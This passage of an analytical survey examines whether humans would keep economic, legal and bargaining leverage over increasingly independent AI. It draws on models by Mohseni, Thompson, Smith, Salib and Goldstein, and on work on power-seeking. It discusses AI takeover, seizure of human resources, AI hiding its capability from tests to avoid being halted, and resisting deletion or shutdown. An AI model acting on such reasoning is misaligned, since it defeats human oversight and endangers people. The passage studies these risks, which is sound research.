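| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.865 | Above |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.632 | Equal |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.393 | Below |

When x̄ is small, the condition amounts to s × (1 − θ) > 1. Humans can therefore contribute less and less without losing out, as long as the productivity of their resources rises fast enough. If only 1% of the AI's output depended on people, they could still beat the baseline once their resources were more than 100 times as productive. Mohseni doubts that this could continue indefinitely, because people need land, food and energy, and technology can reduce the amounts they need only up to a point. When θ reaches 1, no level of productivity is enough, because every unit that humans hold is then a pure loss to the AI.

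### The price within the limit

The exchange condition shows only that a good deal for humans is possible. The deal they actually get also depends on bargaining power. Keep θ at 0.6, so that the AI would still gain from any deal giving humans less than 0.4, and suppose that humans would lose half their baseline payoff if bargaining failed (δ = 0.5). Their disagreement payoff is then 0.316. Nash's rule gives these results:

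| AI bargaining power p | Human share | Human payoff |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Near 0 | 0.40 | 0.865 |
| 0.5 | 0.21 | 0.65 |
| 0.8 | 0.13 | 0.49 |
| Near 1 | 0.08 | 0.316 |

With equal bargaining power, humans end up just above the baseline. As the AI's bargaining power approaches 1, they fall to their disagreement point, which is half of what they had before AI, even though 40% of the AI's output still depends on them. At that extreme, they would get no more even if the AI could produce nothing without them. The AI would give them more only if they needed more to stay productive.

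This result depends heavily on δ. If humans could walk away with everything they had before, no amount of bargaining power could push them below the baseline. Mohseni points out that δ can be positive without a war, because an AI that outbids people for land, energy and materials also reduces what they have to fall back on, as the boat did to the fisherman.

On Mohseni's hypothetical example path, with s = 3, humans fall below the baseline when the AI can produce about 34% of its output alone. If only the exchange condition mattered, they would stay above it until about 67%. A similar gap appears in a wider test of 16,384 combinations of values. The exchange condition held in 62.3% of them, but humans stayed above the baseline without the AI's care in only 36.8%. These percentages depend on the ranges Mohseni chose, so they are not probabilities.

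### Costs that humans can impose

Humans also have leverage if they can make a failed bargain expensive for the AI, for instance by cutting off its electricity. This loss is γ, which the calculations so far have set to zero. Counting it, an AI without care would agree to leave humans above the baseline only if

x_h < (1 − θ) + γ

Humans have two kinds of leverage, the AI's dependence on them and their ability to destroy what it could produce, and the two add together. If s is 5 and θ is 0.9, the AI's dependence supports a share of 0.1 for humans, but they need 0.2, so they must also be able to destroy more than a tenth of what the AI could produce. If the AI needs nothing from them, they must be able to destroy more than a fifth. A relationship that rests only on such threats is no longer mutualism, because the AI would be better off if humans did not exist, which would give it a reason to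 get rid of the threat.

Mohseni argues that this leverage shrinks as the AI grows if the damage humans can do grows more slowly than the AI's capability. If humans can destroy 30 units of output when the AI could produce 100, γ, the ratio of the two, is 0.3. If the AI can later produce 1,000 and the damage stays the same, γ falls to 0.03.

But some kinds of damage grow with their target. If people could shut down a fifth of the world's data centres, the AI would lose about a fifth of its output, however productive those data centres had become. In that case, γ falls only if the AI gets better at protecting or dispersing what it relies on. A far more capable system probably would, but that needs an argument about security, separate from the one about growth.

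### What the model leaves open

Mohseni states that the model does not show that humans will lose their leverage. Its results follow from the assumption that as AI becomes more capable, it also becomes more independent, gains bargaining power, is harmed less by conflict and can harm humans more. If new tasks for people keep appearing, AI's dependence on humans need not end.

The model is also highly simplified. It assumes that the AI's output jumps to its full level as soon as humans get the share x̄, but in reality the AI's dependence on humans would probably weaken one industry at a time. Most of the results also treat each population as a single bargaining party. The use of Nash's rule is also a choice. A different rule can change which bargain the parties reach, but not the exchange condition, which follows directly from what the AI would gain by cooperating.

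The most contested of these assumptions is that independence will rise close to 1. Mohseni says the dependence would end if AI could do all human work, or if robots could run the whole supply chain for computing. Some economists reply that people could keep earning a good living even if AI were better at everything.

### Comparative advantage

The best-known version of this reply comes from the economics writer Noah Smith's *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (2024). Smith explains that a person has a comparative advantage in whatever they do best relative to the other things they could do, so even someone who is worse than everyone else at every task has one.

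In Smith's example, a certain amount of computing power produces $1,000 of value if an AI uses it for a one-hour medical appointment, and $2,000 if the AI uses it for electrical engineering. A human doctor produces $200 in the same hour. If she would produce only $20 as an engineer, the two produce $1,020 in total when the AI sees the patient and she does the engineering, and $2,200 when they swap. It therefore makes sense for the doctor to see the patient, even though the AI would produce five times as much value doing so.

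This works only while AI is scarce in some way that people are not. If there were spare computing power and no engineering left to do, the AI would see the patient too. Smith answers that the AI will always have something better to do, because a richer society has more to spend. He thinks the value of AI's best uses rises without limit, however much computing power there is.

Comparative advantage determines who should do which job, but it doesn't guarantee a living wage. The doctor can earn up to $200 an hour, which is enough to live on if her food, housing and energy cost $150 per hour worked. If the owners of AI bid those costs up to $300, she can no longer live on her earnings, even though medicine is still her comparative advantage.

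Smith himself allows an exception to his argument. Humans don't run on computing power, but they do need energy, and so does AI. If more energy were all it took to make more computing power, he writes, it could make economic sense to starve people in order to run more AI. He thinks this unlikely, partly because chip factories have become steadily more expensive while energy prices have changed little, which suggests that factors other than energy limit the supply of chips. He also expects governments to step in. When he reposted the essay in 2026, he supported legal limits on data centres so that AI never takes too much of the land and energy that people need.

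The exception matters because if people's livelihoods depend on governments holding AI back, they depend on political leverage, which comparative advantage does not supply. Mohseni adds that comparative advantage shows only that θ is below 1. For exchange to keep humans above the baseline, the value of what they add must also exceed the share they need.

### Wages when machines can do every job

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) models how wages would change on the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined here as AI that can perform every task humans can. It ranks tasks by how much computation a machine needs to do them. Machines can do every task below a threshold, which rises over time, and only people can do the rest. The tasks complement one another, so cheap machine work at first makes the remaining human work more valuable, and wages rise. Eventually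 too many workers compete for too few tasks, so labour is no longer scarce and a worker earns no more than a machine that does the same work.

Wages can keep rising until automation is well advanced and then fall suddenly. In one example, capital is ten times as plentiful as labour and tasks are strong complements. Wages rise until machines do a little over 80% of tasks, then fall by about 85% before machines reach 91%. Rising wages are therefore poor evidence that people will keep their economic leverage.

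Korinek and Suh also simulate full automation within 20 years and within five, starting from an economy in which workers receive 66% of income. After full automation, the wage is 0.5 units, nearly two-thirds below the roughly 1.4 implied by their starting values, and it stays there while output grows by 18% a year. In the five-year case, the wage collapses after about three years.

The pace of automation matters because wages depend on whether investment keeps up. If there are always some tasks that machines cannot do, and enough new capital accumulates to keep human labour scarce, wages can rise forever. In another simulation, a burst of automation makes wages collapse, but they start to recover around the ninth year as capital catches up. If the model includes a resource in fixed supply, such as minerals, wages instead fall to the return on capital, even with an endless supply of tasks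 that only people can do. This result is close to Smith's exception for energy, though the reasoning is different.

In *We Won't be Missed*, the economist Pascual Restrepo (2025) describes an economy in which AI can do any work, given enough computing power, and computing power grows without limit. In this economy, a worker's wage settles at or below the cost of the computing power that would replace them, but it stays above zero because that computing power has other uses.

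Restrepo also explains why AI and humans would not specialise in the way a simple account of comparative advantage suggests. If people kept an essential task to themselves, it would hold the economy back as the supply of everything else grew, so using computing power for that task too would become profitable. People might keep other work, such as hospitality or live performance, but only where an economy can grow without more of it.

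Labour's share of income nevertheless goes to zero. Once the economy has 99 times as much computing power as it would take to replace every worker, workers get at most 1% of total income. Yet Restrepo shows that their total wages would be no lower than before AGI. Some of them could always set up a zone without AI and produce what they did before, so in a competitive market the wider economy must pay them at least that much.

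This is consistent with the wage collapse that Korinek and Suh describe, because the two models use different baselines. Restrepo compares AGI with an economy in which computers do no work. Korinek and Suh start with machines already doing 61% of tasks, which has made human labour scarce and expensive, so wages fall from a much higher level. In their model too, the wage under full automation equals the wage with no automation.

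The zone without AI also works only if people can leave and take what they need with them. In the fisherman's case, there must still be fish near the shore. Restrepo acknowledges that the argument fails if production needs other scarce resources, since people in the zone would have to compete with the AI economy for them. He thinks the damage would be limited, because AI would help expand the supply of land and energy, and because people own those resources and would collect the rent. Their property rights would protect them only as long as someone enforced those rights.

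Even if wages stay high and people are richer than ever, they could lose the economic leverage to defend what they have. In Restrepo's fully automated economy, labour's share of income (1 − θ in Mohseni's terms) goes to zero. That share is also the fraction of output that would be lost if everyone stopped working, so a general strike, which would halt today's economy, would have almost no effect.

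Some work may resist automation. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (Bara, 2025) extends Restrepo's model to account for physical skills being harder to automate than many intellectual ones. If essential physical tasks remain impossible or extremely costly to automate, labour keeps a positive share of income. Whether they remain so depends on progress in robotics, which the extension takes as given.

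Society could also reserve some jobs for people, such as priest and judge, which Korinek and Suh call "nostalgic jobs". Enough of them could keep wages growing after full automation became possible. But the customers would presumably be other humans, who would need their own income or property to pay for the work. If AI systems came to hold most of the resources, they might not want the services of a human priest.

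### Horses and mitochondria

Horses are the usual example of a useful animal that machines replaced. The United States lost most of its horses and mules after tractors and motor vehicles arrived, as Mohseni notes. Horses kept their comparative advantage in pulling things, but according to Smith, keeping them took urban land and human effort that had become more valuable in other uses. Food was not the problem, since calories had become cheaper.

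The analogy with horses fits an AI that doesn't need humans but could use what they consume. It is weaker in another respect, because humans start with property, governments and weapons, which horses never had. The dispute is over whether humans would keep these advantages, and the history of horses provides no evidence on that.

A far weaker partner can survive for a very long time without having much say over its life. Mitochondria, which supply cells with energy, descend from bacteria that began living inside other cells well over a billion years ago and have stayed there ever since. Mohseni gives two reasons to find this less comforting. The host still needs what mitochondria do, and at least one organism, the single-celled *Monocercomonoides*, lost them once it no longer needed them. Most of the mitochondrion's genes have also moved into the host's nucleus, which gives the host control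 over the mitochondrion. Domestic animals survive on similar terms, with humans managing their reproduction.

### Competition and chokepoints

The discussion so far has assumed a single AI. If several AI systems competed to work with humans, people could use one system's offer to get better terms from another. This competition can undo the harm from unequal bargaining power. Mohseni finds that it raises the human share to 1 − θ, the most that exchange can support. In the earlier example with θ at 0.6, humans would get 0.4 of the resources and a payoff of 0.865, well above the baseline.

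Competition cannot make anyone want what humans supply. At θ = 0.9 the same competition brings them a share of 0.1, below the baseline, and at θ = 1 it brings them nothing, however many bidders there are. Copies of one model, or systems run by one company, might also bargain together instead of competing. Thompson (2026), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, argues that rivalry would restrain even AI systems that could take what they wanted, because people could flee to one that took less, but this too depends on the systems valuing what people produce.

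Competition among humans weakens their bargaining position. Suppose two identical groups of people can each supply everything the AI needs, and each would have a payoff of 0.316 without a deal. If one group asks for 0.6, the other can ask for 0.5 and win the deal. They keep undercutting each other until they ask for only 0.316, which is no more than they would have without a deal. Mohseni shows that this happens however much the AI depends on what they supply. Leverage therefore comes from controlling a chokepoint, meaning something the AI needs and cannot get elsewhere.

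The argument that competing groups would undercut each other assumes that either one could meet all of the AI's demand. If the AI needed both, neither could replace the other, and each would have leverage. This is why millions of workers with similar skills can earn good wages today. Groups can also stop undercutting one another by forming a coalition, as trade unions do, but a coalition of all humanity would be hard to hold together.

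Advanced chips are an obvious chokepoint, and some proposals for governing AI rely on controlling them. In one of Mohseni's examples, an elite of 5% of the population controls the computing supply chain. Even if the AI cares nothing for humans, this elite stays above its baseline until the AI can produce 92% of its output alone. The other 95% need the AI to care about them much earlier, when it can produce only half of its output alone. The example assumes that they have less bargaining power than the elite and more to lose from conflict. Without those two assumptions, they would not need the AI's care at that point. Both assumptions are plausible for people whom the AI can easily replace.

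The rest of the population would then depend on how the elite chose to treat them. Mohseni compares this to states that raise little of their revenue from taxing their citizens, which tend to be less accountable to them. A government funded by automated industry would need its citizens' work even less than an oil state does.

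## Whether trade, law and promises would hold against a stronger party

Bargaining theory assumes that both sides keep their deals. A superintelligence might be strong enough to take what it wanted without a deal, and according to premise 3 of the argument, self-interest would then give it no lasting reason to spare humans. Some economists and legal scholars disagree, arguing that robbing or destroying humanity would often be against the interests of even a system that cared nothing for people.

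### How a robber can profit from restraint

Thompson makes the most detailed case. He assumes a superintelligence that gives no weight to human welfare and wants as many resources as it can get. In his example, it makes paperclips and needs zinc, which humans own. He then removes humanity's protections one at a time.

At first, human governments can still punish theft, for instance with fines, limits on electricity and computing power, or the loss of a bond that the AI has posted. The AI would rather steal zinc than buy it, but would rather buy it than steal it and be punished, so it buys whenever the threat of punishment is credible. Humans will carry out the threat only if punishing harms them less than tolerating the theft. If a theft does them 5 units of harm, they will punish it when punishing does them 3 units of harm but not when it does 8, and in the second case the AI steals. So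 even while humans are strong, they might sensibly tolerate some thefts, as they do with ordinary crime.

Next, Thompson supposes that the AI is too strong to punish but has equally strong rivals, each dominant in its own area. People can flee with some of their equipment to an area where the local AI takes less. An AI that takes everything will then have little to take in later years, so it may do better by taking a smaller amount each year from people who stay. The threat to leave works only if some rival takes less. Thompson suggests that one might need less zinc or be more benevolent. People also can't take mines and farmland with them.

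If the AI systems collude, or one of them dominates the rest, people have no alternative to turn to. Thompson, drawing on the economist Mancur Olson's work on dictators, argues that even an AI in that position has a reason for restraint. A ruler who expects to stay in power gains when his subjects produce more, because he can tax them again next year.

Let S be what the AI gets in the year when it takes everything. In each later year it gets only s, because people have lost the motive to produce much. If it taxes them instead, it gets T every year. A discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, measures its patience: a unit next year is worth δ units today. Taxing forever is then worth T/(1 − δ), and taking everything is worth S + δs/(1 − δ). Taxing is at least as good if

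T/(1 − δ) ≥ S + δs/(1 − δ)

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ and rearranging gives

δ(S − s) ≥ S − T

The left-hand side is the discounted fall in the AI's takings from this year to the next if it takes everything. The right-hand side is what it gains this year by taking everything instead of taxing. If S is 10, T is 4 and s is 1, the condition becomes 9δ ≥ 6, so the AI taxes if δ is at least 0.67. At δ = 0.9, taxing is worth 40 and taking everything is worth 19. At δ = 0.5, the values are 8 and 11, so the AI takes everything. The same condition applies when people can flee, but s is then what the AI collects after they have left.

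Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient, since a digital system can keep backups and has no natural lifespan. Some researchers have proposed building AI systems that care only about the near future, hoping this would make them less likely to seek power or resist shutdown. Thompson warns that this could backfire, because a powerful, impatient system would have more reason to plunder.

But patience also depends on how secure the AI's position is. Suppose it has a 40% chance each year of losing its territory to a rival or successor. It should then discount next year's income to at most 60% of its value, however long it could live. At δ = 0.6, taking everything is worth 11.5 and taxing is worth only 10. During an intelligence explosion, each generation of systems might soon overtake the last, so few could count on collecting taxes for long.

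Thompson's last case is an AI with no long-term stake, which has one chance to take from humans. He adapts the economist Peter Leeson's study of trade with bandits in precolonial west central Africa. People produce only enough to live on, so they aren't worth robbing. If the AI wants more, it must pay in advance for goods that people haven't made yet. They deliver because the AI would otherwise recover the debt by taking what little they have.

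The AI pays in advance only if the delayed goods are worth more to it than ignoring humans. If the goods would be worth 4 immediately and ignoring humans is worth 3, the AI must value the delayed goods at 75% or more of their immediate value. A less patient AI leaves people alone, and they go on living at subsistence.

Thompson concludes that the worst outcome occurs only if humans can't punish the AI, they can't flee, and the AI is short-sighted. He doesn't claim that life would be good otherwise. He accepts that his reasoning about taxes applies equally to slavery, where a patient owner would provide food, health care and education as long as these raised the slaves' output.

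### When the AI could use the resources better

All of Thompson's cases without effective punishment assume that humans are worth more to the AI as producers than as victims. In the taxing case, this means T is larger than s. He treats s as whatever the AI can still take from a population that has lost its reason to work. But an AI that seized farms, mines and power stations could also run them itself, or replace them with something it valued more.

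Suppose the stronger party collects 4 a year in taxes from a region, but would get 5 a year by clearing the region and filling it with its own machines. S is still 10. Taxing is now worth at least as much as seizure only if 5δ ≥ 6, or δ ≥ 1.2. Since δ is below 1, seizure is worth more however patient the stronger party is. At δ = 0.9, taxing is worth 40 and seizure 55. At δ = 0.99, the values are 400 and 505.

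Losses from conquest would not necessarily deter the AI either. Suppose it loses 50 units in the first year to fighting and rebuilding, then gets 5 a year instead of the 4 a year it would get by leaving people alone. It would make up the difference after another 54 years, and it would attack if its δ were above about 0.98. A less patient AI would leave people alone. This is the reverse of Thompson's example, where patience protects people, so his warning about short-sighted AI systems holds only while T is larger than s.

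The blog post *Might law save us from uncaring AI* describes the same threshold informally. It suggests that, at first glance, a powerful AI would take people's property once a replacement could use it so much better that the gain covered the costs of taking the property and replacing the people. But if the AI's output depends heavily on human work, evicting people would destroy much of the gain. Thompson replies that comparative advantage could still make human work worth keeping. However, Smith's exception for energy applies here too, because the AI might turn what it seizes into more processing power.

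Payment in advance has the same weakness. People can refuse to make something that doesn't exist yet, but the ore is already in the ground. If the AI can mine it without them, people can't protect the mine by threatening to stop work.

Thompson also considers an AI that wants nothing humans own but harms them as a side effect, for example through pollution. He suggests that humans could pay it to stop, and would offer more if the damage were greater. But his example is an AI that doesn't rely on anything people supply, so it is unclear what they would pay with.

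### Retiring in someone else's country

In *Prefer Law to Values* (2009), Robin Hanson puts his hopes in law. When he asked his students what kind of robots they would want in the future, most chose weak, short-lived ones that would be easy to kill. Hanson thinks this is a mistake, and compares it to choosing a country to live in. Most people would look for a place where they could prosper without fear for their lives or property. Few would look for stupid and sickly inhabitants, or study surveys of the inhabitants' values.

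Hanson argues that while robots are not vastly more capable than people, humans should want them to be able and law-abiding, because such robots make good trading partners. Later, when people have few useful skills left, they will be more like retirees abroad. They will live on what they own, and will most need the robots to respect property. Hanson expects their "retirement income" to buy a comfortable, though not central, place in such a rich world.

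If property rights held and the economy grew a million-fold, humans who owned one millionth of it would have as much as the whole economy produces now. *Seek Peace, Not Values* argues that people could ensure many surviving descendants if they save modestly now and property rights stay secure. It adds that the rate of war and theft has fallen greatly over the last few centuries.

He expects property to stay secure because robots will need law too. If they use the same law with each other as with humans, robbing humans would weaken the rules that protect robots from one another. This is a better argument than an appeal to robots' good nature, and it doesn't require humans to be useful.

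But the protection disappears if robots can make an exception for humans. Legal systems have often protected some groups and not others. Edward I expelled England's Jews in 1290, after heavy royal taxes had impoverished them, without making his other subjects' ownership of land less secure. Robots would find it at least as easy to distinguish humans from robots as Edward's officials did to distinguish Jews from Christians. An exception would be harder to make if ownership were so mixed, through shared companies and debts, that robbing humans also meant robbing many robots.

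The argument also requires several powerful parties that need law to protect them from one another. A single dominant AI would not need that protection. A commenter on Hanson's post objected similarly that fair markets have existed only where something stopped the most powerful from cheating. The commenter thought that many competing AI systems might provide that check, but that a single centralised power would not.

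In *Chalmers Reply #2*, Hanson also favours having older generations pay younger ones to preserve specific loyalties. He calls this easier and safer than the alternative he is arguing against, and says it has many successful precedents. Pensions work somewhat like this. But this requires each older generation to still own something that the younger one can't simply take, and generations of AI could follow one another within months.

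### Rights for AI systems

In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), legal scholar Peter Salib and philosopher Simon Goldstein propose giving AI systems the legal right to make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as companies can. They aim to protect humans, so their argument does not rely on the systems being conscious or deserving rights.

They start from the law as it stands. AI systems are property, so a company may delete or retrain one whose goals differ from its own, and it has good commercial reasons to do so. A system that expects this has reason to resist, and if it does, the state will take the company's side. Salib and Goldstein model the result as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by attacking whatever the other does, although both would do better at peace:

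| | Humans attack | Humans leave the AI alone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The AI attacks | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, humans 0 |
| The AI leaves humans alone | AI 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

If humans attack, the AI gets 1,000 by attacking too and nothing otherwise. If humans leave it alone, it gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 otherwise. The AI therefore attacks in both cases, and humans reason the same way. Only the order of the payoffs matters, and it reflects an assumption that striking first beats having to defend. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that other games might describe the situation better, and say they chose this one partly because it is the hardest to escape.

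Threats of punishment do not help, since an AI that already expects deletion has nothing more to lose. A right not to be deleted helps only sometimes. In one example, humans still make the AI work for them, but its payoff is 1,500 for obeying and 1,000 for fighting, so it obeys. If the right were weaker and the payoff for obeying were only 900, it would fight. Humans also cannot credibly promise to keep honouring such a right, because they give something up by honouring it and gain nothing in return.

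A treaty not to fight would fail too, because no court would survive an attack to enforce it. But if an AI agreed to design a vaccine in return for computing power and either side cheated, a court could order compensation. Salib and Goldstein suppose that each such exchange gives each side 3 units. A successful attack gives the attacker 5,000 but ends trade, and after 1,667 exchanges each side would have earned 5,001. The prospect of billions of contracts therefore makes peace more valuable than conquest. An AI with property also has something to lose, so fines and other penalties can begin to deter it.

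This would change the game, but war would still be possible. If one side expects the other to attack, its best reply is still to attack, since that brings 1,000 instead of nothing. If lasting trade is worth 6,000 to each side, a party should choose it only if it thinks the other is at least 50% likely to do the same. If trade is worth 10,000, a one-in-six chance is enough. Salib and Goldstein think that law can help too, by giving both sides an obvious arrangement to coordinate on.

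A more serious difficulty is that trade yields repeated gains in their model, while conquest yields only a single share of the limited value that exists today. The winner could keep using what it had seized. If the captured resources yielded an AI 4 units in the time that one exchange would have yielded 3, trade would never catch up. The same threshold appears in Thompson's model, where the AI stops taxing people once it can use their resources better itself.

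Salib and Goldstein therefore limit their proposal to systems of roughly human ability, with wide margins on either side. They exclude "high-power" systems, which could reliably overpower humanity and might need nothing from it. They think comparative advantage could keep even some superintelligent systems within the range where trade is worthwhile. They do not claim that contract rights would prevent conflict with the machines in the original argument, which have far outgrown any need for humans.

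Mohseni makes a broader objection to relying on law. Contract rights support trade only while trade is worth more to the AI than breaking the contract, and a fully independent AI gains nothing from trade with humans. Holding that AI to the law would require an enforcer stronger than humans. If the enforcer were another AI, people's safety would depend on whether it cared about them. The enforcer could also be a constraint built into the first AI, which is a form of value alignment.

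### Promises from a party that is growing stronger

Humans might try to settle terms with the AI while it still needs them, but a party that is growing stronger cannot credibly promise to keep those terms later. Political scientists call this a commitment problem. Mohseni takes the idea from James Fearon and Robert Powell, who used it to explain why states fight wars that leave both sides worse off. A declining state may attack a rising one while it still can because it doesn't trust the rising state to respect a peaceful settlement once that state is stronger.

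In *Will AI and humanity go to war?*, Simon Goldstein applied this work to AI. According to Mohseni, Goldstein argued that commitment problems and failures of information are unusually likely between humans and AI. One reason to expect commitment problems is that an intelligence explosion might shift power within months, whereas states usually gain on one another over decades.

Suppose humans and an AI have one unit of resources to divide in each of two periods. Humans can halt AI development now and be sure of 0.7 in each period, or 1.4 in total. Halting wastes some of the resources, so the AI gets only 0.1 in each period. If development continues and nothing is wasted, both sides could do better, with humans getting 0.75 in each period and the AI 0.25.

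By the second period, however, the AI will be strong enough to hold humans to what they would get without a deal. Suppose that amount has dropped to 0. Humans will then get nothing in the second period, whatever the AI promised in the first. The most it can offer them for waiting is the whole unit in the first period, so waiting is worth at most 1.0 to them. Halting development is worth 1.4, so no deal holds and humans halt, even though another division would have left both sides better off.

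If humans' fallback drops only to 0.5, waiting can bring them up to 1.5. The AI might give them 0.95 now and 0.5 later, a total of 1.45, and keep 0.55 for itself, compared with 0.2 if they had halted. This deal needs no promise about the second period, because the AI has already compensated humans for the loss it will cause. In the first period it can add at most 0.3 to the 0.7 that humans would have anyway, so a deal is possible only if their fallback drops by no more than 0.3.

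Even if the AI fully intended to give humans 0.75 in the second period, they would halt development unless they could tell that it would keep its word. The example assumes that humans can halt development, which requires every company and country to stop.

### Binding AI systems early

Mohseni analyses a more general version of this problem, in which halting preserves the two sides' existing agreement. He finds that humans halt when the AI stands to gain the most independence and bargaining power. If the AI could commit in the first period to a division in the second, humans would no longer halt when continuing could leave both sides better off.

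An AI that cared enough about humans would not need to bind itself, because humans could expect good terms later anyway. In Mohseni's example, however, the AI would need to care almost as much as possible. Moderate care makes wasteful halting more common in that example, because it gives humans a better deal in the first period and so more to protect by stopping there.

He therefore advises people to act while they can still halt the transition, by building mechanisms that commit AI systems to future terms. Those terms have to be negotiated, and the AI will have more bargaining power if people wait. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* similarly argues that agreements to share power once AI reaches human level are feasible only if people work on them before the explosion begins.

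Besides being well timed, a commitment device has to restrain a system that may later be able to outthink whoever enforces it. Thompson notes that rulers have sometimes limited their own powers so that their subjects would invest more, and suggests that an AI might accept a fixed tax schedule or a cap on its share for the same reason. But an AI would keep such a limit out of self-interest only while human investment was worth more to it than the freedom it gave up. A bond held by humans is stronger at first, because the AI forfeits it by cheating, but it becomes useless once the AI can take it back by force.

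Humans also have to know when to halt an AI, and the AI may have reasons to keep them from finding out. Mohseni considers a case in which people would halt any system they knew to be highly capable. Let V be what a system gains if people let it continue, and η the chance that a test catches it hiding its ability. The system hides its ability if it would lose less than (1 − η)V by doing so. If V is 100 and η is 0.3, it hides unless it would lose at least 70.

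If a decision to halt depends on capability alone, and highly capable systems are not too common, all of them hide their capability, including those that care about humans. Concealment is therefore no evidence of bad intentions. Mohseni concludes that the decision should not depend on capability alone, because tests would otherwise fail to reveal capability in the systems people need to know about.

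### Fast and slow shifts of power

Extending the two-period example to five periods can also show how a gradual shift avoids a breakdown. At the start of each period, humans can halt development and keep their current fallback for all remaining periods. Their fallback starts at 0.7 and reaches 0 in the fifth period. The AI has all the bargaining power, so in each period it gives humans just enough to make waiting as good as halting.

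| Period | Fallback per period | Total from halting now | What the AI gives humans this period |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.70 | 3.50 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.65 | 2.60 | 0.95 |
| 3 | 0.55 | 1.65 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the first period, humans could secure 3.5 units by halting. If they wait, they can still secure 2.6 by halting in the next period, so the AI needs to give them 0.9 now. It can give them this much, as well as what each later period requires, so humans never halt. The AI never breaks a promise, because each deal covers only the current period. If the humans' fallback had dropped from 0.7 to 0 after the first period, the AI could have offered them at most 1 unit for giving up 3.5, and they would have halted at once.

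A fast shift in power therefore breaks agreements that would hold under a slower one. The further ahead people look, the slower the shift must be. With 20 periods left instead of five, humans would give up more by letting their fallback shrink, and the AI could compensate them only if the fallback fell by no more than about 0.016 after the first period.

A slow shift preserves peace but not the human share. Humans receive at least 0.8 in each of the first four periods, more than the 0.7 they could have kept by halting at the start, and then nothing in the fifth. The collapse can't be predicted from their earlier income, because they receive part of that income in exchange for the leverage they are giving up.

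## Whether entities that do not need humans would leave them alone

Suppose humans have lost all their leverage, so neither trade nor the threat of punishment protects them. They could still live safely if the stronger party had no reason to disturb them.

An AI could have such a reason without disliking anyone. Yudkowsky's best-known line on the subject is that the AI neither hates nor loves you, "but you are made of atoms which it can use for something else." Nate Soares defends this claim in *But why would the AI kill us?* for an AI completely indifferent to humans. Soares heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky founded.

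He argues that plants, animals and people contain energy, and that an indifferent AI would take it whenever extracting it yielded more energy than it used. The Sun's far larger supply would be no reason to stop, because the AI could take both. Enclosing the Sun to collect all its light would freeze the Earth even if the AI never touched anything on it. Soares estimates from memory that burning a square metre of the biosphere yields about ten times as much energy as a day's sunlight on the same area. If so, burning all living things would provide, only once, as much energy as about ten days of sunlight, and land, metals and the sunlight itself would matter far more to the AI.

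The stronger party might also want to remove a threat. People who have built one superintelligence could build another that might challenge it. Soares thinks it would be easier to kill everyone than to keep watching for such attempts. A commenter on his post replied that even several superintelligent guards per person would use little energy compared with what keeps the person alive. This reply is convincing for an AI in full control of the planet. An AI that has only just gained the upper hand might not have guards to spare, so this motive is probably most dangerous early on.

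Finally, industry could harm people as a side effect. In a reply to Soares's post, Christiano finds this more plausible than a shell around the Sun, and a rough calculation supports him. Humanity uses about 20 terawatts of power, nearly all of which ends up as heat. If an AI economy doubled this every year, power use would reach about 20,000 terawatts in a decade. That is a sixth of the sunlight the Earth absorbs, enough to warm the planet by roughly ten degrees Celsius, but less than a ten-billionth of the Sun's output.

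### Why most goals favour gathering resources

The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro (2008) and Bostrom (2012) argued that agents with very different final goals would pursue many of the same intermediate ones, an idea called instrumental convergence. The page *Instrumental Convergence*, on the companion website to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares such agents to drivers with different destinations, almost all of whom need fuel. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) lists the usual candidates for these shared goals: staying in existence, keeping one's present goals, gaining resources and information, becoming more intelligent, and keeping one's options open.

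The argument applies best to open-ended goals, where more resources always help. An AI trying to prove as many theorems as possible can use every extra computer, while one trying to prove a particular theorem can stop when it has the proof.

Alexander Turner and colleagues (2021) expressed the idea mathematically. In their model, an agent moves between states that carry rewards. Its power in a state is roughly the reward it can expect to collect from then on, averaged over the goals it might have. Thorstad (2026) explains and criticises this model in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*.

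In a simplified case, a patient agent can either switch itself off for good or enter a room with three positions and stay in whichever has the highest reward. The off state and the three positions each get a different reward at random. The off state gets the highest reward in one case out of four, so the agent enters the room in the other three. With 99 positions, the agent switches itself off in only one case out of 100.

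Turner and colleagues proved a general version. They started with any beliefs about what the rewards might be and considered every way of rearranging the rewards among the states. Under certain conditions, if one act keeps open at least as many options as another, at least as many rearrangements favour the first act as favour the second. Shutdown closes off every option, so most rearrangements favour avoiding it. Turner and colleagues also conjectured, but did not prove, that very patient agents would tend to gather resources at the expense of other agents.

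Thorstad objects that the count depends on how the model divides up the world. Suppose the off state were replaced with 99 states in which the agent harmlessly counts sheep and can never leave. One of these states would have the highest reward in 99 cases out of 102, so the same reasoning predicts that most agents would choose to count sheep forever. If that prediction is right, the danger has an easy solution. But the prediction seems absurd, which suggests that counting states is a poor guide to what agents will do.

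We can also infer little about any particular AI from the theorem, because developers do not pick goals at random. Goals that favour shutdown could become common or rare through training, and the theorem does not determine which.

Even if power would help an agent, the agent may not do whatever it takes to get it. Thorstad says that money would serve many of his goals, yet he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare and the rule of law. For humans to lose everything, an AI must want power so much, or care about people so little, that it is willing to ruin them to get it. The argument about resources explains why an AI's indifference to humans would be dangerous, but it still depends on the premise that the AI is indifferent.

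Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, also studies agents with randomly selected desires. He finds that they tend to make choices that leave less to chance and to keep their desires from changing. According to Thorstad, Gallow also finds that they tend to keep their options open, but points out that disempowering humans might close off some options by leaving fewer agents to interact with.

Tarsney is more sympathetic to the idea of convergence. He shows that power is useful for most goals in a fairly general model, but also that we often can't rank an agent's options by how much power they give it without knowing what it wants. For example, whether an army or a laboratory gives an agent more power depends on what it would do with them. The ranking becomes clearer when the agent could gain absolute or nearly absolute power, because being able to bring about any outcome is useful whatever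 the goal.

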